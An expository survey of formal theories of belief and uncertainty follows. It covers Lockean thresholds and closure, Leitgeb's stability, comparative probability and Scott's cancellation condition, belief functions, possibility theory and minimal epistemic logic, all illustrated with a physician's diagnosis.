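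With the physician's probabilities of 0.7 for flu, 0.2 for a cold and 0.1 for an allergy, closure holds at some thresholds, fails at higher ones, and holds again at still higher ones.

| Threshold | Propositions believed | λ* | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | {F}, {F, C}, {F, A}, {F, C, A} | 0.7 | yes |
| 0.75 | {F, C}, {F, A}, {F, C, A} | 0.8 | no |
| 0.85 | {F, C}, {F, C, A} | 0.9 | yes |
| 0.95 | {F, C, A} | 1 | yes |

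At a threshold of 0.75, the only proposition with probability λ* is {F, A}, which includes allergy, with probability 0.1, but excludes a cold, with probability 0.2. A physician who raises her threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 stops believing that the patient has flu but still holds two beliefs that together entail it. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes one of the two, the belief that the patient does not have a cold.

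Apart from the trivial belief set that contains only certainties, a probability has as many closed belief sets as it has steps. Flaminio and colleagues say that there is a step at a state if the less probable states have a positive total probability and the state's own probability exceeds it. Here the probability of flu exceeds 0.3, the total for the less probable states, and that of a cold exceeds 0.1, so there are two steps. A probability is big-stepped if all the states have different probabilities and each exceeds the total of the less probable ones. In a fair lottery no state is less probable than any other, so there are no steps and no threshold of 0.99 or below gives closed beliefs.

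Closure also becomes expensive as the number of open possibilities grows. If the strongest belief B contains n states, each is more probable than the whole of 1 − P(B), so P(B) must be greater than n(1 − P(B)). Rearranging gives

P(B) > n/(n + 1).

A strongest belief with two states must have a probability above 2/3, and one with 99 states must have a probability above 0.99. A fixed threshold λ also limits the number of states in B. Every state in B must have a probability above 1 − λ, since otherwise the probability of its negation would reach λ. Hence B has fewer than 1/(1 − λ) states, a limit that Douven and Rott credit to Gerhard Schurz. With a threshold of 0.9, a physician who starts with 40 possible diagnoses can have closed beliefs only if she believes that the correct diagnosis is one of nine or fewer.

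### Repairing a belief set that is not closed

Flaminio and colleagues also show how a small change in the probabilities can close the belief set. If a proposition X has probability below λ, they multiply the probability of every state in X by λ/P(X) and that of every state outside X by (1 − λ)/P(not-X). This raises the probability of X to exactly λ and preserves the ratios between states within X and between states outside it. If X already reaches the threshold, nothing changes. The adjustment is an instance of Richard Jeffrey's rule for learning something without becoming certain of it.

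The new belief set is closed, with X as the strongest belief, if after the rescaling the least probable state in X is more probable than all the states outside X combined. If that state had probability p before the rescaling, the condition is pλ/P(X) > 1 − λ. At the problematic threshold of 0.75, the physician can choose X = {F}. Flu rises from 0.7 to 0.75, a cold falls from 0.2 to 0.167, and an allergy falls from 0.1 to 0.083. She now believes the patient has flu, and her beliefs are closed. Her beliefs are not closed if she chooses X = {C, A} instead. A cold then has probability 0.5 and the other two illnesses have 0.25 each, so she believes both {C, A} and {F, C} without believing that the patient has a cold.

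Of all the probability distributions that give X probability λ, the rescaled one is closest to the original as measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. In the first example the absolute changes in probability add up to 0.1, whereas becoming certain of flu would have made them add up to 0.6.

If a colleague tells the physician that the patient has flu, and she half trusts him, raising her confidence in flu to 0.75 is a cautious response. If nobody has told her anything, the same change is hard to justify, because she would be raising her confidence to fix beliefs that did not fit together, while the Lockean thesis was meant to derive her beliefs from her confidence.

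### Believing what stays probable

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, reaches the same closed belief sets through what he calls stability, the idea that an agent's strongest belief should stay probable whatever compatible evidence turns up. A proposition X is stable at level r (0.5 ≤ r < 1) if P(X | Y) > r for every Y that has positive probability and shares at least one state with X.

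We need not check every Y. The most damaging one leaves only the least probable state s in X, along with everything outside X. Given that Y, the probability of X is P(s)/(P(s) + P(not-X)), which is above 0.5 exactly when P(s) > P(not-X). This is the condition on B in the 2025 theorem. For a general r, the condition is

P(s) > r/(1 − r) × P(not-X).

Suppose the physician learns that the patient does not have flu. Her probability for "flu or cold" drops from 0.9 to 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, which is still above 0.5, while her probability for "flu or allergy" drops from 0.8 to about 0.33. So "flu or cold" is stable at 0.5 and "flu or allergy" is not. Flu alone is also stable, because only evidence compatible with flu counts, and no such evidence lowers its probability below 0.7.

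Leitgeb proves a theorem connecting stability to closure. Suppose an agent's beliefs are closed, her strongest belief B has a probability above 0.5, and she believes everything at least as probable as B. This is possible if and only if B is stable at 0.5 (and, if B has probability 1, no smaller proposition also has probability 1). The full Lockean thesis then holds, with P(B) as the threshold. Stable propositions with probability below 1 are also nested. If X and Z were both stable and neither contained the other, a state found only in X would have to be more probable than a state found only in Z, and vice versa, which is impossible.

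So the Lockean thesis and closure are compatible if the agent's probabilities help to fix the threshold. The physician may use 0.7 or 0.9 but not 0.75. Flaminio and colleagues describe stability as a stronger requirement than closure because they set r equal to the Lockean threshold. Stability at r = 0.5 coincides with closure. With a threshold of 0.9, {F, C} is the strongest belief in a closed set, but it would be stable at level 0.9 only if the probability of a cold exceeded 9 × 0.1 = 0.9.

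In a fair lottery, any proposition that leaves out a ticket contains states with probability 0.01 and excludes states with a total probability of at least 0.01, so it is not stable. The agent therefore believes that some ticket will win but has no belief about which tickets will lose. Leitgeb finds this sensible, because her equal degrees of belief are little guide to what she should believe.

#### Does stability allow too little belief?

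When r is 0.5, a small change in the probabilities can alter the lottery verdict. Suppose that one of the 100 tickets has a probability of 0.0099 of winning and the other 99 share the rest equally, with just over 0.01 each. The proposition that one of those 99 wins is now stable. The agent therefore believes that the less probable ticket will lose, at a probability of 0.9901, but suspends judgement on every other ticket, although each has a probability of 0.989999 of losing. Nothing about the tickets seems to justify treating them so differently.

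A higher r removes this oddity but makes stable propositions rare. Extending a calculation that Rott had made for three and four states, Douven and Rott sampled up to ten million probability distributions uniformly at random and counted how many allow at least one belief that is less than certain. At r = 0.9, about 18 per cent do with three states and just under 12 per cent with 1,000. The plain threshold rule at 0.9 allows such a belief in 51 per cent of cases with three states and in practically all cases with ten. Under a rival closed rule by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly, which discards states that are much less probable than the likeliest one, the share also approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows.

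The figure of 12 per cent comes almost entirely from cases in which the agent rules out only the least probable state. With many states, these make up about 96 per cent of the successful cases. At r = 0.9, she can rule out that state if it has less than a ninth of the probability of the next one up, which happens in roughly one draw in nine. So even the agents in the successful cases believe very little. The charge depends on r, since Douven and Rott note that at r = 0.5 the chance of finding an uncertain belief is 1 for any number of states. But r = 0.5 is the level at which the uneven lottery causes trouble.

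How much the percentages matter depends on whether randomly drawn probabilities resemble those of real people. Douven and Rott defend the random draws by arguing that, a priori, a rational person's probabilities are no more likely to lie in one region than in another. That is reasonable for someone we know nothing about, but people form beliefs after collecting evidence, and good evidence concentrates probability. If a reliable laboratory test gives flu a probability of 0.95, then flu is stable at 0.9, however many other illnesses share the remaining 0.05. The result is a problem mainly for beliefs that leave many possibilities open, such as the belief that the culprit is one of a few dozen suspects.

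#### How finely to divide the states

Stability also depends on how finely the agent divides the states. If flu comes in three equally probable strains, each has a probability of 0.233, which is less than the combined 0.3 for a cold or an allergy, so "flu" is no longer stable at 0.5. The physician can still believe "flu or cold", because its least probable state, a cold at 0.2, outweighs the allergy at 0.1. With seven equally probable strains, each has a probability of 0.1, the same as an allergy, and she can believe only what she is certain of, although her probability for flu is still 0.7. A coarser division can make a belief stable. In the lottery, an agent who distinguishes only "ticket 1 wins" from "ticket 1 loses" has two states with probabilities 0.01 and 0.99, and may believe that the ticket will lose.

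One can accept this and say that belief always answers a question, which the division into states represents. Someone asking which strain the patient has may then hold different beliefs from someone asking whether it is flu. The idea has independent support. Jovićević's *A Semantics for Weak, Question-Sensitive Belief* takes up recent work in which philosophers argue from ordinary belief reports that belief is sensitive to questions and that forming a belief is sometimes a matter of guessing. The drawback is that closure holds only among answers to one question. An agent who asks about each of the 100 tickets separately can again believe that each will lose, but she must give up those beliefs as soon as she asks which ticket will win.

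Many philosophers also hold that it is irrational to believe that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds. Staffel (2016) examines whether the stability theory can respect this constraint, and doubts that any theory based only on probabilities can. If a newspaper misprints one lottery result in a hundred, a printed result has a probability of 0.99. Most people would believe the printed result, but they would not believe that their own ticket had lost if that were equally probable.

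### Doing without closure

The other way out of the paradoxes is to keep the threshold and give up closure under conjunction, as Kyburg and Foley do. Kyburg distinguishes two forms of inconsistency. In the strong form, somebody accepts a single self-contradictory statement, such as "it is raining and it is not raining". No Lockean agent does this, because a contradiction has probability 0. In the weak form, each belief is consistent on its own, but the beliefs cannot all be true together. Kyburg regards the weak form as normal and gives the example of scientific measurement. We can be practically sure that any given reading lies within three standard deviations of the true value, and also practically sure that at least one in a thousand readings does not. We have no reason to reject any one reading rather than another.

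Logic remains useful to such an agent because the loss of confidence has a limit. If k propositions each have a probability of at least 1 − ε, the chance that at least one of them is false is at most kε. Their conjunction, and anything that follows from it, therefore has a probability of at least

1 − kε.

No independence assumption is needed. At a threshold of 0.99, a conclusion from two beliefs has a probability of at least 0.98, and deriving a contradiction takes at least 100 beliefs. The same limit holds for belief functions, because if the focal sets inside A have a total mass of at least 1 − ε, and so do those inside B, then the focal sets inside both have a total mass of at least 1 − 2ε. In the two-test example, the belief in flu was as low as it could be, at 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Necessity measures are the exception, since a conjunction is exactly as certain as its least certain part.

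Kyburg connects the loss to action. On his account, accepting a proposition means treating it as true within a certain range of stakes. If the ratio of costs to benefits always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 is as good as certainty. Someone who rejects two hypotheses at the 1 per cent level may act on either rejection at stakes of up to 100 to 1, but on both together only at stakes of up to 50 to 1.

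Foley's version of the view also makes sense of the author's preface. If each of n claims reaches the threshold λ, the probability that at least one is false is at most n(1 − λ). The author can believe that at least one is false only if this probability also reaches λ, so λ can be at most n/(n + 1). An author with a threshold of 0.99 therefore needs at least 99 claims before she can believe all of them and also that at least one is false. James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens (1999) used the lottery and the preface in this way to work out what degrees of confidence could underlie a person's pattern of beliefs.

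The usual complaint is that an agent without closure can accept every premise of a valid argument but not its conclusion. This seems right for long arguments, since people do trust a proof less the more uncertain steps it has. It is harder to accept for short ones. For example, at a threshold of 0.75, the physician believes that the illness isn't an allergy and that it isn't a cold, but suspends judgement on whether it is flu.

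Her beliefs then no longer correspond to any epistemic state. Any set E of live possibilities that made her believe both {F, C} and {F, A} would have to lie inside {F}, so she would also believe that the patient has flu. Minimal epistemic logic cannot describe her either, because in that logic □p and □q together entail □(p and q). A logic for Lockean belief must drop or weaken this conjunction rule. Makinson studies which other rules of inference still hold without conjunction, and partly restores conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which loses some reliability when it is used. He also looks for criteria for when an inconsistent set of beliefs is reasonable to keep.

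## What can be recovered from judgements of the form "more likely than"?

The Lockean thesis starts from numerical probabilities. A physician may find it hard to say whether her confidence that a patient has flu is 0.7 or 0.75, but easy to say that flu is more likely than a cold. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti therefore asked whether probabilities could be derived from comparisons like this.

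X ≽ Y means that an agent considers X at least as likely as Y, X ≻ Y means that she considers X strictly more likely, and X ≈ Y means that she considers them equally likely. Her ordering fits a numerical measure g if X ≽ Y holds exactly when g(X) ≥ g(Y).

### De Finetti's axioms

De Finetti proposed five axioms, here in the form that van Eijck and Renne (2014) give in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*:

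- The certain proposition is strictly more likely than the impossible one.
- Every proposition is at least as likely as the impossible one.
- For any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then X ≽ Y exactly when "X or Z" ≽ "Y or Z".

The last axiom, quasi-additivity, plays the same role in these orderings as addition does for probabilities. It lets us ignore whatever two propositions have in common, so comparing "flu or cold" with "flu or allergy" is the same as comparing a cold with an allergy. The ordering given by the physician's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 satisfies the axiom, but those given by her belief and possibility degrees do not. A cold and an allergy both have belief 0, but "flu or cold" has belief 0.8 and "flu or allergy" only 0.5. A cold has possibility 0.5 and an allergy 0.2, but "flu or cold" and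 "flu or allergy" both have possibility 1.

Every ordering that fits a probability obeys the five axioms. In 1949 de Finetti conjectured the converse for finitely many states. According to Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, he was replying to the mathematician George Pólya, who thought that numbers should play little part in modelling belief. Ten years later Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture with an ordering over five states. It contains these four comparisons:

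{a, b} ≻ {c}
{a, c} ≻ {b, d}
{b, c} ≻ {a, e}
{d, e} ≻ {a, b, c}

Suppose a probability fits these four comparisons. Their left-hand sides add up to 2P(a) + 2P(b) + 2P(c) + P(d) + P(e). The right-hand sides add up to the same expression, so it would have to be greater than itself.

An ordering can contain these comparisons and still obey all five axioms. One example gives a, b, c, d and e the weights 4, 5, 9, 8 and 10, so that the two sides of each comparison weigh the same (9, 13, 14 and 18). The only other ties come from adding the same states to both sides of one of these four comparisons. The ordering ranks all 32 propositions by weight and breaks each tie in the direction of the listed comparison it comes from, regardless of any shared states. Quasi-additivity holds because shared states never affect the result. Transitivity holds because no three propositions have the same weight, so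 breaking the ties cannot create a cycle. With four states or fewer, de Finetti's axioms are enough to guarantee a probability measure that agrees with the ordering.

### Scott's cancellation condition

In 1964 Dana Scott stated the missing condition in a simple form. It applies to two lists of propositions of equal length, X₁, ..., Xₘ and Y₁, ..., Yₘ, where every state belongs to as many of the Xs as of the Ys. If Xᵢ ≽ Yᵢ for every i < m, then Yₘ ≽ Xₘ.

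Suppose the first list is "cold" and "flu or allergy", and the second is "allergy" and "flu or cold". Each illness occurs once in each list, so an agent who considers a cold at least as likely as an allergy must therefore consider "flu or cold" at least as likely as "flu or allergy". This is an instance of quasi-additivity. *Compatibility of Quantitative and Qualitative Representations of Belief* (Wong, Yao and Lingras, 2013), a paper from the early 1990s, derives the whole axiom from lists of length two. The lists X, Y, Z and Y, Z, X give transitivity. The five-state ordering satisfies the condition for lists of up to three events but violates it for lists of four, because its first three comparisons require {a, b, c} ≽ {d, e}.

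The condition is necessary because both lists have the same total probability. If every X but the last is at least as probable as the corresponding Y, the last X cannot be more probable than the last Y. The condition is also sufficient, given de Finetti's first three axioms. Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown probabilities of the states. By a standard theorem, such inequalities have no common solution only if we can add some of them, possibly using one several times, to get a contradiction like the one above. Any such sum gives two lists that violate Scott's condition.

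Snow gives a reason for counting how often each state occurs. Suppose an agent must choose one proposition from each of several pairs, and wins $1 for every chosen proposition that turns out true. With the four pairs above, she picks the four on the left and expects to win more than she would with the four on the right. But both sets pay $2 if the state is a, b or c, and $1 if it is d or e. Snow concedes that this is less serious than a guaranteed loss, and it counts against the agent only if her comparisons are supposed to guide such choices.

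The cancellation conditions form an infinite series, one for each length of list. Slinko (2007), in *Additive Representability of Finite Measurement Structures*, reports that no finite part of the series is equivalent to the whole, although finitely many conditions are enough for a fixed number of states. With n states, it is enough to rule out contradictions that involve up to n + 1 different comparisons. Peter Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 would be enough, but Marston Conder and Slinko found that six are too few for seven states.

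### Orderings that fit a belief function

Belief functions need weaker axioms. Wong and colleagues keep de Finetti's first, third and fourth and replace the other two with these:

- If Y entails X, then X ≽ Y.
- If Y entails X, X ≻ Y, and Z is incompatible with X, then "X or Z" ≻ "Y or Z".

The second is quasi-additivity in one direction, for nested propositions only. A belief function obeys it because, if Y is contained in X and X is more likely than Y, some focal set must lie inside X but not inside Y. That set also lies inside "X or Z" but not inside "Y or Z", since Z contains none of the states in X that are outside Y, so "X or Z" is more likely than "Y or Z".

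An ordering fits some belief function if and only if it obeys these axioms. The proof builds the function from the bottom of the ordering upwards. The impossible proposition, and everything tied with it, gets the value 0. Each later group of tied propositions gets a value at least 1 higher than the previous group's, and at least as high as the total mass already placed inside any proposition in the group, because otherwise that proposition would need a negative mass. Each proposition's own mass is its value minus the total mass already placed inside it. Finally, we divide all the values and masses by the value of the certain proposition.

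For the ordering of the physician's beliefs, the construction gives 0 to the propositions without flu, 1 to "flu" and "flu or allergy", 2 to "flu or cold" and 3 to the certain proposition. The resulting degrees of belief are 1/3 in flu and 2/3 in "flu or cold", whereas hers were 0.5 and 0.8. For the ordering of her probabilities, it gives the eight propositions the values 0 to 7. All the mass falls on single illnesses, so the result is a probability function, with 4/7 for flu, 2/7 for a cold and 1/7 for an allergy.

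De Finetti's axioms imply the weaker axioms, so every ordering that satisfies de Finetti's fits some belief function. This includes the five-state ordering that no probability fits. A belief function can reproduce that ordering by putting a little mass directly on a pair such as {d, e}, which raises the belief in the pair without raising the belief in d or e alone.

Belief functions also fit orderings that violate quasi-additivity. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People tend to prefer a bet on red to one on black, but also a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". As Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) point out in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, these preferences violate quasi-additivity if we read them as comparisons of likelihood. A belief function with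 mass 1/3 on red and 2/3 on {black, yellow} fits them, since it gives red belief 1/3 and black 0, but "black or yellow" 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3.

### Comparative possibility

For possibility, Dubois proposed a stronger version of one half of quasi-additivity in 1986. He kept the other four axioms of de Finetti's and added:

If X ≽ Y, then "X or Z" ≽ "Y or Z", for every Z.

Z no longer has to be incompatible with X and Y, so it can be X itself. If X ≽ Y, the axiom then gives X ≽ "X or Y". Since Y is at least as likely as the impossible proposition, adding X to both also gives "X or Y" ≽ X. So "X or Y" ≈ X, and a disjunction always ranks equal to its more possible part. Any measure from 0 to 1 that fits the ordering must then obey the maximum rule, which makes it a possibility measure. Wong and colleagues single out this result because, under their own axioms, an ordering that fits a belief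 function may also fit other kinds of measure.

The philosopher David Lewis had already used essentially the same ordering in his 1973 theory of counterfactual conditionals. In this theory, "if X were true, Y would be true" holds when "X and Y" is more possible than "X and not Y" (or when X is impossible). If the physician's patient did not have flu, the patient would have a cold, because a cold is more possible than an allergy. Lewis needed only the ranking, so his theory has no equivalent of the degrees 0.5 and 0.2.

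Comparative necessity ranks X at least as high as Y when not-Y is at least as possible as not-X. Neither it nor comparative possibility can represent Ellsberg's bettors, who rank red above black but "black or yellow" above "red or yellow". In the possibility ordering, ranking red above black forces "red or yellow" to rank at least as high as "black or yellow". Comparative necessity also rules out the bettors' pair of preferences.

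Ordering propositions by possibility breaks quasi-additivity but isn't necessarily irrational. Snow shows that when every state has a different positive possibility degree, the possibility ordering can be translated into a probability ordering and back. From least to most possible, the states have probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the probabilities are big-stepped. X is at least as probable as Y exactly when the part of X outside Y is at least as possible as the part of Y outside X. For instance, suppose "flu or cold" and "flu or allergy" are equally possible, but a cold is more possible than an allergy. Removing flu from both leaves a cold and an allergy, so "flu or cold" is more probable. Snow argues that if one of the orderings is reasonable, the other must be too, since both express the same comparisons.

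### What an ordering leaves open

Suppose the physician has ruled out an allergy and considers flu more likely than a cold, and a cold more likely than the impossible proposition. Wong and colleagues give three measures that fit an ordering of this form.

| Proposition | Probability | Belief function | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cold | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| flu | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
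| flu or cold | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third measure is the plausibility function for masses of 0.3 on a cold, 0.4 on flu and 0.3 on the pair. It is not a belief function, because it gives two incompatible propositions degrees of 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1. The ordering therefore does not determine whether the physician's degrees measure how far her evidence supports a proposition or how far it fails to rule the proposition out. The ordering does exclude a necessity measure, which never gives a positive degree to both a proposition and its negation.

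Even if we assume that the measure is a probability, an ordering over a few states leaves a wide range of values. The ordering that comes from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 fits every probability function in which flu has more than 0.5, a cold has more than an allergy, and an allergy has more than 0. Flu could have a probability of 0.51 or 0.98. But the ordering does determine which belief sets can be closed under conjunction at some threshold, because the condition for closure only compares propositions with each other. Here the candidates for the strongest belief are {F}, {F, C} and the full set, and we need the numbers to know which of them a threshold of 0.65 selects. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) uses the same connection to study how such beliefs change with new evidence.

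If the threshold for belief is a probability above 0.5, then believing X means judging it more likely than not-X. Wolfgang Lenzen used Scott's theorem to give complete axioms for belief in this sense. Van Eijck and Renne reformulate these axioms as a modal logic, but leave open which axioms suit higher thresholds.

Adding more propositions to the ordering can narrow down the probabilities. The physician might compare flu with outcomes of a fair coin. If flu seems more likely to her than at least one head in two tosses, its probability is above 0.75. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, so finding the largest number of them that are together less likely than flu would fix its probability to about one part in a thousand. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) proves that exactly one probability function fits the ordering if the ordering satisfies axioms that guarantee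 a division into n equally likely propositions for every n.

Snow doubts that coins suit de Finetti's purpose, because de Finetti wanted a purely personal account of probability and coins are an external gambling device. The method is also demanding, since the agent must be able to compare flu with any set of sequences. Many authors, including John Maynard Keynes and Peter Walley, reject the axiom that any two propositions are comparable. A credal set can still represent an agent who does not rank some pairs of propositions. X ≽ Y then means that every probability function in the set gives X at least as high a probability as Y.

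### Where does "qualitative" end?

Comparisons contain no numbers, so they seem the natural dividing line between symbolic and quantitative approaches. Ibeling and colleagues test this idea by studying a series of formal languages for probability, from those with only comparisons to those with arbitrary polynomials. For each language, they ask whether finitely many axiom schemes yield all the valid principles, and how hard it is to decide whether some probability function makes a given sentence true (the satisfiability problem).

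The language of bare comparisons provably has no finite, complete set of axiom schemes. Each scheme mentions a limited number of propositions, which can divide the states into only so many groups. Fishburn constructed orderings that obey de Finetti's axioms but fit no probability, although every sufficiently coarse grouping of their states does fit one. For any finite set of valid schemes, one of these orderings therefore obeys them all.

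One solution is to add an unusual rule of inference, which lets a reasoner assume that a fresh proposition, like the toss of a new coin, splits any given proposition into two equally likely halves, provided that the fresh proposition doesn't appear in the conclusion. Together with quasi-additivity and a few basic axioms, this rule yields every valid principle. It is simpler to allow sums in the language, so that "flu is more than twice as likely as a cold" becomes P(F) > P(C) + P(C). A short list of axioms is then complete, including the additivity of probability and some elementary laws about adding and cancelling terms.

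Satisfiability is NP-complete with or without sums, so adding them does not make it computationally harder. It is as hard as deciding whether an ordinary logical formula can be true. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Here the solution is a probability function, and a satisfiable sentence always has one that gives positive probability to few states and whose values are short fractions. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo had proved this in 1990 for their logic of linear inequalities.

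Satisfiability becomes harder to decide when a language can express products of probabilities, even implicitly. If a language can state that two propositions are independent, or that X given Y is at least as likely as Z given W, its satisfiability problem is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ includes NP, and researchers conjecture that it is strictly harder. Comparisons that share a condition don't need products. "Flu is more likely than a cold, given fever" only compares the probabilities of "flu and fever" and "cold and fever", so satisfiability stays NP-complete for a language restricted to such comparisons.

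Multiplication can also force irrational probabilities. Suppose somebody considers "X and Y" exactly as likely as its negation, and X given Y exactly as likely as Y. The first judgement makes P(X and Y) equal to 1/2, and the second makes it equal to P(Y)², so P(Y) must be 1/√2, or about 0.707. By contrast, any consistent set of plain comparisons fits a probability with only rational values, so we can read "more likely" as "true in more cases" among finitely many equally weighted cases.

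These results are a strong argument against using the presence of numerals to separate qualitative from quantitative systems. Sums make a logic more expressive and its axioms simpler without making reasoning harder, whereas comparisons of conditional likelihoods, which contain no numerals, are harder to reason with than "twice as likely". Ibeling and colleagues propose the step from addition to multiplication as the more robust boundary. They also discuss a much stricter use of "qualitative", which covers only systems that allow us to infer "X and Y" from X and Y separately. By that standard even comparative probability is quantitative. The stricter boundary is the one that matters for outright belief, since it separates the belief sets of an epistemic state from those defined by a probability threshold alone.

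### Comparisons in Gödel logic

Comparisons can also be expressed without a special symbol for "more likely". *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic whose inner sentences describe events and whose outer sentences describe how strongly an agent believes them. For an inner sentence φ, the truth value of the outer sentence Bφ is the degree of belief in φ. The outer layer combines these values by the rules of Gödel logic, a many-valued logic with truth values from 0 to 1. "And" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. The implication Bφ → Bψ has the value 1 if φ is believed no more strongly than ψ, and otherwise has the value of Bψ.

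So B(flu) → B(cold) is fully true exactly when the agent is no more confident of flu than of a cold. With the physician's belief degrees, B(cold) → B(flu) has the value 1, since B(cold) is 0 and B(flu) is 0.5, while B(flu or cold) → B(flu) has the value 0.5. Strict comparisons need one more operator, Δ, which leaves 1 unchanged and turns every lower value into 0. The negation of Δ(B(flu) → B(cold)) has the value 1 if she is strictly more confident of flu than of a cold, and 0 otherwise.

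Gödel's connectives cannot add or subtract, so whether a formula is fully true depends only on the order of the values in it. Ordinary people can make judgements of this kind. In an example from Bílková and colleagues, Paula and Quinn both claim a stray dog. It would be odd to be 65 per cent sure that the dog is Paula's, but normal to find her evidence better than Quinn's. Starting from a basic logic with these connectives, Bílková and colleagues obtain complete logics for monotone measures, belief functions and probabilities by adding axioms for the corresponding orderings. For probability they need the whole infinite series of cancellation conditions. A finite set of axioms becomes possible if the outer logic is replaced by one that can add, such as Łukasiewicz's, in line with what Ibeling and colleagues found for sums.

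### Do people's judgements follow any of these rules?

Supporters of comparative probability often say that comparisons are easier to make and more reliable than numbers, but this advantage shrinks when we check a whole ordering. Five states give 32 propositions and 496 pairs to compare, and ten states give more than half a million pairs. Ibeling and colleagues also cite the long line of experiments, beginning with those of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people's comparisons often violate even the principle that a proposition is at least as likely as anything that entails it.

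Many studies have found that human judgements of uncertainty fit probability theory poorly. *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty* (Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné, 2003) reports four experiments on whether possibility theory fits better, and includes graded judgements by radiologists. Dubois and Prade have cited the results as a sign that people in some situations reason about uncertainty by the rules of possibility theory.

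Diagnosis is a good case for comparing probability with possibility theory, because competing diagnoses must share a total probability of 1, but their possibilities have no such limit. A radiologist who assigns 1, 0.5 and 0.2 to three competing diagnoses is badly incoherent if the numbers are probabilities, but coherent if they are possibilities.

A poor fit to probability is only weak evidence for possibility theory, because some common errors break the rules of both. Someone who ranks "X and Y" above X violates monotonicity, which probability, belief functions and possibility theory all require. Ellsberg's bettors violate the ordering axioms for both probability and possibility, and of the three theories only belief functions fit their judgements.

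*Behavioural and theoretical support for ranking theory as an alternative model* reports later experiments, with 168, 63 and 200 participants, on a close relative of possibility theory proposed by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Ranking theory grades disbelief by numbers that start at 0 for no disbelief, and the rank of a disjunction is the lower of the ranks of its parts. Participants used these ranks consistently to express disbelief, and the ranks were related to their subjective probabilities by a logarithm. It is still unclear whether people think in ranks or in probabilities, since somebody who thinks in probabilities could produce such ranks by reporting how many times less likely one thing is than another. Their ratings of disjunctions would be more informative, because if flu and a cold are equally likely, "flu or cold" is twice as probable as either but has the same rank.

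## How does possibility theory match a logic of belief?

Possibility theory and the logic of belief obey nearly the same rules. In the table, p and q are ordinary sentences, and N(p) and Π(p) are the necessity and possibility of the proposition that p expresses.

| Possibility theory | Logic of belief |
|---|---|
| Π(p) = 1 − N(¬p) | ◇p is short for ¬□¬p |
| N(p and q) is the smaller of N(p) and N(q) | □(p and q) holds exactly when □p and □q both hold |
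| N(p) is at most Π(p) | □p implies ◇p |
| N(p or q) can be higher than both N(p) and N(q) | □(p or q) can hold when neither □p nor □q does |

Researchers noticed most of these parallels early on, but *On the relation between possibilistic logic and modal logics of belief*, by Banerjee, Dubois and colleagues, reports that the two fields at first had no formal connection. One difference is that □p is either true or false, whereas N(p) has degrees. For the physician, the necessity of flu was 0.5. If □p means N(p) > 0, she believes that the patient has flu. If □p means N(p) = 1, she believes only what holds in every state that is possible at all, so here her beliefs are all trivial. Any threshold in between also works, since necessity is the only graded measure that keeps beliefs closed under conjunction at every threshold. When 0 and 1 are the only degrees, all these readings are equivalent.

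### Minimal epistemic logic

MEL has two layers. The inner layer is ordinary propositional logic. The outer layer treats each □p, where p is an inner sentence, as a single unit and joins these units with "not", "and" and "or", so no inner sentence occurs without a box.

As before, □p is true in an epistemic state E when p holds throughout E, and the outer "not", "and" and "or" work as usual. As well as the axioms of propositional logic, MEL has three of its own:

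- K: □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- D: □p → ◇p
- Nec: □p, whenever p is a tautology

The arrow means "if ... then", and the only rule of inference is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ.

All three axioms are true in every epistemic state E. K holds because if E lies inside both "p → q" and p, it also lies inside q. D holds because E is not empty, so if it lies inside p it must overlap p. Nec holds because a tautology is true in every state.

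The axioms are also complete, meaning that they yield every outer sentence that is true in all epistemic states. Suppose a labelling of the units □p as true or false satisfies the axioms. The sentences labelled as believed are closed under conjunction, because Nec gives □(p → (q → (p and q))), and two uses of K then lead from □p and □q to □(p and q). Since there are finitely many states, there is a strongest believed sentence. Let E be the set of states in which it is true. If E were empty, the agent would believe a contradiction, and D would imply that she does not believe some tautology, which Nec rules out. Any sentence true throughout E follows from the strongest one, so by Nec and K she believes it too. Every labelling that satisfies the axioms therefore corresponds to an epistemic state. An outer sentence true in all epistemic states is then true under every such labelling, so it follows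 from the axioms by propositional logic.

Epistemic states in MEL are possibility distributions that take only the values 0 and 1, so MEL is the logic of all-or-nothing possibility theory. Nec corresponds to the rule that the certain proposition has necessity 1, and D to the rule that necessity never exceeds possibility. K and Nec together correspond to the minimum rule, by which the necessity of a conjunction is the minimum of the necessities of its conjuncts.

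The match is exact, but it isn't exclusive to possibility theory. Banerjee and Dubois showed that □p can equally well mean P(p) = 1 for a probability or Bel(p) = 1 for a belief function. The frameworks differ only in how they represent degrees of belief below certainty. To represent belief functions in full, Dubois and colleagues attach probabilities to MEL sentences.

MEL was designed for an observer who reasons about someone else's beliefs. Suppose a nurse knows that the physician believes "flu or cold" but has not made up her mind about flu:

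□(flu or cold), ◇flu, ◇¬flu.

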